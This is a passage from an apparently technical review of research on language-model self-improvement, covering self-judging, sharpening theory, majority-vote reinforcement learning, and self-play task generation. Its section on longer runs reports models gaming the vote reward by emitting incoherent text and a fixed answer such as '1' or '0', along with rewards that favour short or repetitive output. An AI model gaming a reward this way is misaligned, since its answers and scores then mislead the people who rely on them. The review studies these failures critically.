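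To test whether the judge caused the loss of variety, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model again with two other filters. When they filtered by the true answers, the loss disappeared, because no wrong answer could get through. When they used a stronger teacher as the judge, the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, variety fell much as before. A stronger judge still accepts some wrong answers, and the model can settle on those.

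Part of the improvement in the first round came from learning the benchmark's required answer format rather than from judgment. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more than the filter could account for. Before training, the models scored higher when the researchers accepted answers in any format than when they insisted on the required one. After the first round, this difference was gone. Self-Instruct had a similar effect on GPT-3, whose low starting score was largely due to rambling. In both cases, the rise in score after self-training can overstate how much the model improved at the task.

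The researchers used the same questions in every round. Yuan and colleagues instead gave their self-rewarding model new prompts each time, which may have delayed the point at which it stopped improving.

### Judging another model's answers

Song and colleagues varied the writer and the judge separately. The gap grew as the judge became larger. It shrank as the writer improved, because better writers make subtler mistakes. A small model judging a larger one did not reliably help.

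Differences in the judges and tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the experiments in which tiny judges worked as well as large ones. Tao and Li trained their 125-million-parameter judge on thousands of human choices, while Song and colleagues used untuned base models given four examples. Song and colleagues also used tasks with right answers, so pleasant wording couldn't make up for a mistake.

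Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the same kind of gap on newer models. They tested 37 models, including reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, on nine benchmarks ranging from logic puzzles to general knowledge. Their measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the writer's overall accuracy, as in the worked example. They confirmed that it predicts what happens when the writer keeps answering, up to ten times, until the judge accepts.

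Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from a judge in the same family, and most from a judge in another family. Models that were better at solving problems more often accepted wrong answers written by themselves or another model in their family, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may well make it again while checking.

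Better solvers also did not gain more from judging themselves, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained very little. This looks like the reverse of Song and colleagues' trend, although the older models in the study did gain more, in line with the earlier results. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work while writing, which would leave fewer errors for a separate check to find. They searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

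Judges from other families may have an advantage partly because the researchers averaged each judge's results over all the writers in other families. A very strong judge was therefore mostly assessing weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to catch. But the gain also fell as the writer's and judge's answers became more alike, so a judge of the same size from another family may add something that self-judgment can't, even if it is no more capable than the writer.

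This study tested only filtering finished answers, without any training. It suggests that a recent reasoning model has little to learn from being asked whether its answer is right, though other forms of self-judgment could work better.

### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

A newer study complicates the finding about trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating them. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to recall the facts and to judge whether proposed answers were correct.

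All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. This gap between recognition and recall opened early in training and usually closed once the models had seen the sentences often enough. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed but recognition declined more slowly, so the gap opened again. A model that can no longer produce a fact may still recognise it, and self-improvement requires this kind of hidden knowledge.

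Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in two commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, by asking them about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

Those rates probably don't hold for the model's own answers, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it already found plausible. If the rates did hold, filtering would raise the model's accuracy from 50% to about 87%. Song and colleagues had models judge their own trivia answers and found no useful gap. The two results are compatible if models are good at rejecting other people's errors but not their own.

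Davidson and colleagues offer another explanation, that the trivia benchmark covers facts that appeared often enough in the models' training data for the gap to close. That is hard to reconcile with the largest Qwen-2 getting 59% of the questions wrong, unless most of the facts it missed hardly appeared in its training data. The researchers did not test self-improvement, so it is still unknown how much a model could gain by filtering facts it has only partly learned.

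They also found that models trained on a changed fact began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. Self-judgment would be bad at removing this kind of error, because the model would let outdated answers through when judging.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues built a theory of self-improvement around sharpening, which means moving a model's probability towards the answers it already rates highly. The rating could come from a written verdict or from the most common answer among many attempts. Their theorems use the simplest rating, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer.

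A language model can need training to give its own most likely answer because it writes one token at a time, and choosing the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it is equally likely to continue in three ways, so each full answer that starts with "A" has a probability of 20%. After "B" it always continues in the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40% and is the most likely. Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to "A" and gives an answer with a probability of 20%.

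Finding the most likely answer can require an impractically long search, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. This is another case in which checking is easier than finding. Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if it nearly always gives the most likely answer on nearly all prompts:

$$\Pr_x\bigl[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\bigr] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

- $\hat\pi$ is the model after training.
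- $y^*(x)$ is the answer to prompt $x$ that the starting model considers most likely.
- $\delta$ is how much probability the trained model may give to other answers, and $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which it may fail.

The obvious way to get there is to sample many answers, keep the most likely one and train on it. This only works if the most likely answer turns up in the sample. The coverage coefficient measures how hard that is:

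$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. If the most likely answer always has a probability of 5%, the coefficient is 20, and it takes 20 attempts on average to see that answer once. The coefficient can be huge for long answers. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its total probability is about 1 in 38,000.

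Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method based on such samples can avoid this cost. The number of samples $m$ must satisfy

$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,\bigl(1 + \log(C/\epsilon)\bigr)}$$

where $C$ is the largest coverage coefficient allowed, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to a constant factor". Keeping the best answer and fine-tuning on it comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning can sometimes beat it by deliberately trying answers that the model rarely writes, if what it learns from them carries over to answers it hasn't tried. The coverage condition also becomes much easier to meet if a nearly most likely answer is good enough, which is closer to real use, where many wordings of a solution are equally acceptable.

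Huang and colleagues tested experimentally whether the most likely answer is correct, since the theory does not establish this. They had several instruction-tuned models write 50 answers to each question and kept the most likely one. This was better than taking an answer at random for every combination of model and task, and better than choosing the most likely token at each step in many cases but not all. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the method favoured short answers, which tend to be more probable, and so discarded reasoning the model needed. With some weak models, picking from more answers made the results worse.

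Training also raised accuracy in the cases the researchers tried. Relative to its starting value, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on a logic benchmark and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B's rose by about 9% on MATH, with large differences between runs. These are favourable cases, because the researchers chose combinations where filtering had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

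### What repeated self-reward guarantees

Huang and colleagues analyse a single round of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the theory to repeated rounds and also uses the model's log-probability for an answer as the reward. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers and learns from the difference between their rewards. The updated model then supplies the rewards for the next round.

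The analysis uses the same quantity as the coverage coefficient, calculated for the model $\pi_t$ after round $t$:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the most likely answer according to $\pi_t$. A large $\kappa_t$ means that the model spreads its probability over many answers. The researchers count one round as a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less, because choosing token by token may then miss it. They show that for some hard problems, no method can bring the failure rate below roughly

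$$\left(\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 answers has a $\kappa_0$ of 10,000, so in these cases a single round with only 10,000 examples can't be relied on.

With more rounds, the starting model is supposed to matter less and less. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the theorem states that with high probability

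$$F_T \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,r^{T-1}}}\right), \qquad r = 1 + \sqrt{nc}$$

- $F_T$ is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its favourite answer, on any prompt and in any round.
- $\gamma$ measures how far the favourite answer is ahead of the runner-up.
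- $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to constant and logarithmic factors".

The starting model's $\kappa_0$ appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 examples per round and $c = 0.01$, each further round divides it by about 3.3. In the researchers' view, this is why self-rewarding can overcome a poor start.

The effect is much smaller than it looks from the formula. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. This means the fading term is never larger than the permanent term, and all the later rounds together can at most halve the bound. If the starting model is very unsure of its answers, $c$ is tiny and the permanent term is large however many rounds follow.

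More important for whether self-rewarding works is how the theorem defines success. The "optimal" answer $y_T^*$ is whichever one the final model assigns the highest probability, so a model that answered every question with "7" would meet the condition perfectly. The guarantee therefore concerns consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. SPIN's convergence theorem at least has a target outside the model, the reference answers.

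A small example shows how the two can come apart. With log-probability as the reward, ideal training raises each answer's probability to a power greater than 1 and then rescales the results. If the power is 2, a model with three possible answers changes as follows:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After round 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| After round 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
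| After round 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

If A is correct, accuracy on this prompt rises from 50% to 98%. If B is correct, it falls from 30% to under 2%, though training is equally successful by the theorem's standard. Whether training helps overall depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right to begin with. Wang, He and colleagues saw both outcomes with a similar reward. Plain self-rewarding made Llama-2 much worse, and label-free reinforcement learning can collapse in the same way if it runs too long.

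The researchers accept that early rounds only make the model more consistent and do not fit any outside preference. They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but the reward in every round is the model's own log-probability, so no outside preference enters the later rounds either. The theory also leaves out the written verdicts that Yuan and colleagues used, which can reflect knowledge that an answer's probability doesn't.

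### A theory of the solver-verifier gap

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict how far self-improvement will go. They describe a model by two numbers. The solver's uncertainty $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary answer. The verifier's uncertainty $U_v$ is the same average for the answers that the model selects from several attempts, using its own scores and probabilities. They assume that the difference $G = U_s - U_v$ drives both numbers down:

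$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b$$

- $t$ is training time, and $E$ measures how strongly the gap drives improvement.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates at which ordinary and selected answers improve, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$.
- $k$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers estimate from data.

The gap then shrinks exponentially, and $U_s$ and $U_v$ level off. If $U_s$ starts at 10 and $U_v$ at 8, $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, and $b$ is 0, ordinary answers improve twice as fast as selected ones and the two meet at 6. The model's ordinary answers end up better than its selected answers were at the start, because the selected answers improved too. For a given starting solver, a larger initial gap leads to a better end point.

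Sun and colleagues chose these equations by analogy with potential energy in physics rather than deriving them from how language models learn. The curves explain over 90% of the variation in uncertainty during ten rounds of training on Phi-4-mini. But many processes that slow down over time look roughly exponential, so a good fit is weak evidence that the gap is the cause. Taken literally, the equations also implausibly imply that if two models start with equally good selected answers, the one with worse ordinary answers will finish ahead.

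Lower uncertainty also doesn't show that a model has become more able, because the training directly raises the probability of the selected answers and so should reduce uncertainty whether or not they are right. The researchers therefore measured accuracy as well, and it rose. They also compared three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model from different stages of its developers' training. The version with the least earlier training had the largest gap and improved fastest, while the fully trained one had little left to gain. That agrees with Lu and colleagues' results on reasoning models, and may help explain why Qwen3-8B learned so little from grading its own stories.

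Finally, they tested what a stronger model could add. In some runs, a limited number of answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, replaced the answers that the trainee had selected. The table shows accuracy on the training questions, averaged over three schedules for introducing DeepSeek's answers:

| Model and task | Start | Own answers only | With some of DeepSeek-V3's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
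| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

The models gained 13 to 26 points without DeepSeek-V3's help, and adding its answers raised scores by at most about 3 more. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91% on GSM8K, so its answers could add little there. On MATH it scored 60%, well above both models, and its answers helped both. A full set of its answers might have helped more. The gains without DeepSeek-V3 are much larger than the few points that Song and colleagues got from filtering on GSM8K, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting or from repeated training on the same questions.

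## Reinforcement learning without answer labels or human-written tasks

When a model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from an answer key. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the matching solutions more likely. Someone still has to supply the problems and their answers. Since 2025, researchers have tried to remove both requirements. Label-free reinforcement learning replaces the answer key with the agreement among the model's solutions or the model's confidence in them. In task-inventing self-play, the model also writes the problems.

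### Voting instead of an answer key

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a vote among the model's own answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without the correct answers.

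A majority vote helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. A vote over many attempts will almost always pick the right answer, and training on that answer can teach the model to solve the problem reliably. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the same procedure teaches the model to give that wrong answer consistently.

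The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AIME 2024 is a competition with 30 problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Starting checkpoint | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
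| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 90.9 | Not reported |

The gains in mathematics are large, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B they carried over to benchmarks it had not trained on. On MATH-500, training on majority-vote answers worked nearly as well as training on the same questions with the correct answers. On AMC, another competition, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy was over 20 points higher than the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues set the length of each run in advance, at 80 passes through AIME and 10 through MATH-500, so we can't tell from these results how long the gains would have lasted.

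Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish answers properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% on the medium ones, a difference that mathematical ability alone doesn't explain. It also wrote its longest answers to the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. After training, those answers averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% of them were right, a gain of 45 points, compared with 17 points on the hardest problems. In the Self-Instruct experiments, rambling had lowered untuned GPT-3's score in much the same way.

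Voting worked on AIME even though the vote was right for only 37% of the questions at first. Zuo and colleagues explain that about 92% of the rewards for individual attempts were still correct, because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the right answer appears 3 times in 64 attempts and the most common wrong answer appears 11 times. The vote picks that wrong answer, but the other 50 attempts are also wrong and correctly get no reward, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

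But in this example all 11 rewarded answers are wrong, and the 3 right ones get no reward. In Rad and colleagues' terms, the judge approves more bad answers than good ones, so training should make the model worse at this question. High reward accuracy can't explain the improvement on such questions. More likely, the model learned something from the questions where the vote was right, such as how to lay out an answer, that helped it with the others.

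Two later papers found less favourable cases. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and found that the model's answers came to agree with each other much faster than under training with correct labels, without a matching rise in accuracy. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model can even fail problems that its majority vote had solved before training.

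### Longer runs and collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same kind of vote to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three collections of human-written problems. They then tested it on different problems. On MATH and on AIME problems from earlier years, training with the vote worked as well as training with correct answers. At its peak, training with the vote roughly doubled the original model's average score on three competitions.

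The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. The model improved on these for 400 to 600 steps, reached about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then got worse. By step 1,200, it responded to every problem with a string of incoherent text followed by the answer "1". This earned a perfect reward because all the answers agreed. The researchers saw a similar collapse on DAPO with the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, and on MATH when they trained for more than two passes through the data.

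*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example. After 846 steps of training on science questions, with rewards set by vote, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel, right after deriving the correct formula. The model could evidently still work through the problems, but training had taught it to give the answer most likely to match its other attempts.

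*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of how far this kind of training can go. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual method when there is an answer key. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards, one based on voting and four on the model's confidence. All five helped at first, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

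The rewards failed in different ways. Training with voting led to a slow decline, as did training with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from uniform. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Two other rewards averaged the model's confidence over all tokens. This removes the advantage of short answers but favours repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

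He and colleagues explain the early gains and the collapse by sharpening. If training reached its ideal result after each vote, the probability $p$ of the majority answer would become $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how close training keeps the model to its previous version. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 4, a majority answer with a probability of 40% rises to 73% after one update and 91% after two. Real updates raise the probability by less, but they still raise it whether or not the answer is right.

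They then prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up always giving it. Accuracy would then settle at that of the original vote. But in the larger experiments, Zuo and colleagues' models ended above their original vote, and the collapsed models ended far below it. Training on one problem evidently changes the votes on others, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them much worse.

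Experiments on single problems support this. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, its usual answer went from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in only three cases. In the other 22, the model just became more confident. But training on any one of six problems for which the most rewarded answer was usually wrong led the model to solve two unrelated problems it had previously got wrong.

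Training set size also mattered. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but runs with 512 or more collapsed. With the smaller sets, the model's answers to each problem soon agree, so it has nothing left to learn and the gains stop. That may be why training on a small test, as in TTRL, looks safer than training on a large collection.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid collapse:

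- They held out 1% of DAPO with its correct answers, about 170 problems, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked.
- They took all the votes from the original model before training, so that the model couldn't change the labels. This was about as good as voting throughout and much more stable.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Results were then comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers, and there was no collapse in three passes.

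Early stopping requires a few human labels. The other two can work without any, because the share of votes for the most common answer can be used to measure difficulty. Another approach, *Co-rewarding* (2025), compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. This stayed stable on three Qwen models for which plain voting declined sharply. But a model with a misconception can give the same wrong answer to both versions, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that agreement gives no independent guarantee that an answer is correct.

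### Invented tasks that a program can check

Voting still needs human-written questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had the model write its own, in the form of small programming puzzles. A puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model must then work out one part from the others:

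- the output, given the program and the input
- an input that produces a given output
- the program, given some examples of inputs and outputs and a short description

Python checks the answer by running the code. To reward the model for proposing useful puzzles, the researchers have it attempt each one several times and measure its success rate $\bar r$:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

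The reward is zero for a puzzle that the model always or never solves, 0.875 for one it solves once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one it solves half the time. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the model can still solve occasionally, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty.

Running a program in Python shows what it returns, which provides an external check on the model's answers, but Python isn't a teacher because it can't write a better program or explain an error. No other model supplied tasks or answers during training. The human contribution was the three kinds of puzzle, the prompts, the safety checks and one trivial starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

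| Starting checkpoint | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

Mathematics improved most, although the model trained only on code. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the training teaches general reasoning. But part of the gain could come from eliciting ability the model already had. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion one, which probably doesn't reflect their relative ability. After training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.8, almost the same as the 46.7 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its developers' own tuned version.

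Absolute Zero's best-known result is that its 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. However, the comparison model started from plain Qwen2.5-7B. From that same checkpoint, Absolute Zero scored 46.8, slightly worse than training on 57,000 human-written tasks but still impressive for a method that uses none.

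Learning to propose better puzzles helped only a little. When the researchers trained the model to solve puzzles but not to propose them, the average was 45.4 instead of 46.8. On tests similar to the puzzles, the two larger Coder models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest seemed to level off. Zhao and colleagues don't describe a collapse.

Training can still collapse when the reward is accurate. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming with a grader that checks the code. The share of problems it solved rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. This was a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared in shorter runs with several random seeds and with a 3-billion-parameter model.

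This collapse differs from the ones under voting, where the reward kept rising while accuracy fell because the model had learned to give matching answers without being right. In Lin's runs the reward was correctness itself, so reward and accuracy fell together, and wrong labels can't be the cause. Lin attributes the fall to over-optimisation, in which training narrows the model to a few brittle patterns and overwrites its broader knowledge of programming. Penalties for changing the model too much didn't prevent it. After a chain of ten short runs, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 20.7% of problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compared with 11.8% with the simpler algorithm. But within each run, performance still fell about 17 points from its peak.

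So the answer-key experiments in the previous part are a better control than Lin's. Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on the same DAPO problems using correct answers, and it kept improving slowly after the voting run had begun to fail, which shows that voting caused the failure in that case.

### Invented tasks with no outside check

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the code executor as well. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes problems, and another, the Solver, answers them. The Solver is again rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The Challenger gets the highest reward for problems on which the Solver is about 50% confident, and it is penalized for repeating itself.

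After three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had gained an average of 3.81 points in general subjects, and OctoThinker-3B 3.65. The gains were modest, but no person or other model supplied tasks or answers during training.

The model learns most from problems on which it is half sure, but the vote is also quite likely to be wrong on those problems. Shafayat and colleagues got stable training by choosing easier problems, whereas the Challenger learns to avoid them. Harder problems probably make labels from a vote less accurate, a problem Absolute Zero avoids by checking answers with Python.

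*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) trains a single model in two competing roles. The Challenger learns to write tasks on which the Solver earns a low reward, and the Solver learns to earn a high one. The method needs no collection of tasks, but it may still depend on outside judgment. Its reward can come from a correctness check or from preferences, and a preference model may have learned from people or from a stronger model.

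Stories and advice have no final answer to vote on. For these, *G-Zero* (2026) has a Proposer write a question together with a hint. The model answers with and without the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint. As in SPIN, the preferred answer is fixed in advance, so nothing outside the model checks whether the hint improved it.

Having another model write the tasks still helps. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) keeps the task writer frozen and selects tasks that suit the Solver's current level. This method was competitive with R-Zero in less than half the training time. Replacing the task writer with a model available only through an API improved the Solver further. Such a model may well be a stronger teacher, even though it writes only questions.

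The lack of an outside check matters less when a model can easily check its own work. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-1.7B judged its own solutions, and its score rose from above 60% to over 80%. They class this as an external reward because arithmetic doesn't depend on the model's opinion. But the model did the checking, and the untuned base version learned with only one of the two prompts they tried. Instruction tuning, a form of outside support, seems to have made the model a reliable judge.

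### What the starting checkpoint already knows

All of these methods amplify what the starting checkpoint can already do, so the history of that checkpoint matters more than in ordinary fine-tuning. He and colleagues ran the same voting procedure on four models and tracked the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key:

| Starting checkpoint | Earlier training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
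| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | Failed by step 40 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Instruction tuning | Improved at first, then collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pretraining only | Near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | Stayed above 80% throughout |

The only model that remained stable had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger reasoning model. The voting run never called DeepSeek-R1, but the votes were reliable because of what the model had already learned from it. The same applies to DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which gained 17.5 points on AIME in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, and to the Tülu checkpoint, which had learned partly from GPT-4o's answers.

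Qwen base models seem to be unusually good starting points. He et al. find them more stable than Llama, which is consistent with Shao et al.'s 2025 work on spurious rewards, meaning rewards that don't track whether an answer is right. He et al. also came close to testing such a reward. They chose 32 problems for which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained the model on its own votes. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the correct answer, but the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC.

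The model can't have learned those solutions from the labels, because the labels were wrong. The training must have brought out something the model could already do, such as settling on an answer or presenting it in the required form. A rise in a Qwen model's mathematics score is therefore weaker evidence that the reward was informative. The same method should also work on a model from another family, though the gains there are usually smaller. For example, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points to Llama-3.1-8B and 10.2 to the Coder version of Qwen2.5-7B. But Llama gained only 4.5 points from training on human-written problems, so the method itself isn't the main reason for Llama's smaller gain.

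One possible explanation is that the base model has already seen the test problems. The MATH problems have been public since 2021, and AIME 2024 took place months before the Qwen2.5 models came out. If a model partly remembers an answer, the vote can make it give that answer reliably, which looks like better reasoning. AIME 2025 is a fairer test because it took place after Qwen2.5's release. On it, Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B from one correct answer out of 30 to four, and the Coder version from one to three. Memory of the test therefore can't account for all of the improvement, but a gain of two or three problems is too small to show how much it leaves unexplained.

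Pretraining text can also contain output from other models, as it did for Olmo 3 Base. The best-known voting experiments started from Qwen2.5-Math. Its technical report is subtitled "Toward Mathematical Expert Model via Self-Improvement", which suggests that earlier Qwen models helped make its training data. A larger model from the same developer can be a stronger teacher, just as GPT-4 can.

Pretraining data could hide a teacher's contribution. Suppose a stronger model writes worked solutions to a million problems, and a developer adds them to the pretraining text. The resulting base model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and voting raises this to nearly 100%. Without the solutions, the model might have been right only 5% of the time and made the same mistake 20% of the time, and voting would have reinforced the mistake. The paper on the voting run would describe the same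 procedure in both cases. A direct test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on text from before chatbots existed, and give both the same voting run.

### Starting with no human text

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by starting from random weights. Two small models, a generator and a learner, train together. The generator writes short programs in a language that has only a handful of instructions but can express any computation. A computer runs the programs, and the learner trains to predict each program's output one byte at a time. Neither model trains on human text.

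The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Difficulty wouldn't work, because random noise is as hard to predict as anything and has nothing to teach. The researchers instead reward programs whose output would push the learner's weights along the same line as its recent learning:

$$r = \Bigl|\sum_j p_j\, g_j\, d_j\Bigr|$$

- The sum runs over all the learner's weights, numbered by $j$.
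- $g_j$ is the gradient for weight $j$, meaning how fast the learner's error on the program's output changes as that weight changes.
- $d_j$ is how far the weight has moved since the halfway point of the run so far.
- $p_j$ rescales the weight's contribution in the same way as the training algorithm does.

The generator earns little reward for output that the learner has mastered, which produces almost no gradient, or for noise, which produces a gradient in a direction unrelated to earlier progress. By round 512, the generator had found programs that print the Fibonacci numbers and quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these in 164 million random programs.

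The learner's predictions of real text, images, music and speech improved steadily with more computing power, although it had trained on none of them. It also learned simple tasks from examples in its input. With enough examples, it could reverse a string or look up an item in a list almost perfectly. A model trained on randomly chosen programs improved much more slowly and could hardly do these tasks, so the adaptive choice of programs was important. On text and code, though, the learner did worse than a model trained on human-designed artificial grammars.

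Some human influence remains. The researchers chose the reward after trying several others. They also used the learner's error on web text and DNA to set the learning rate and other training settings, so the method isn't quite zero-data. It still received far less support than any other method here.

Cowsik and colleagues suggest that a model's error depends on its size and on two kinds of knowledge:

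$$\text{error} = e_0 + a\,M^{-\alpha} + b\,W^{-\beta} + c\,S^{-\gamma}$$

- $M$ is the size of the model.
- $W$ is the amount of information it has about the particular world, such as words, names and events.
- $S$ is the amount of general structure it has learned, such as copying, counting and nesting.
- $e_0$ is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of all three, and the other letters are constants.

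Self-play can keep increasing $S$ as long as there is computing power, but it adds nothing to $W$. For example, practicing with programs can't teach a model the capital of France or what the word "capital" means. The researchers therefore don't present their method as a replacement for human text, but they think it might be a useful supplement.

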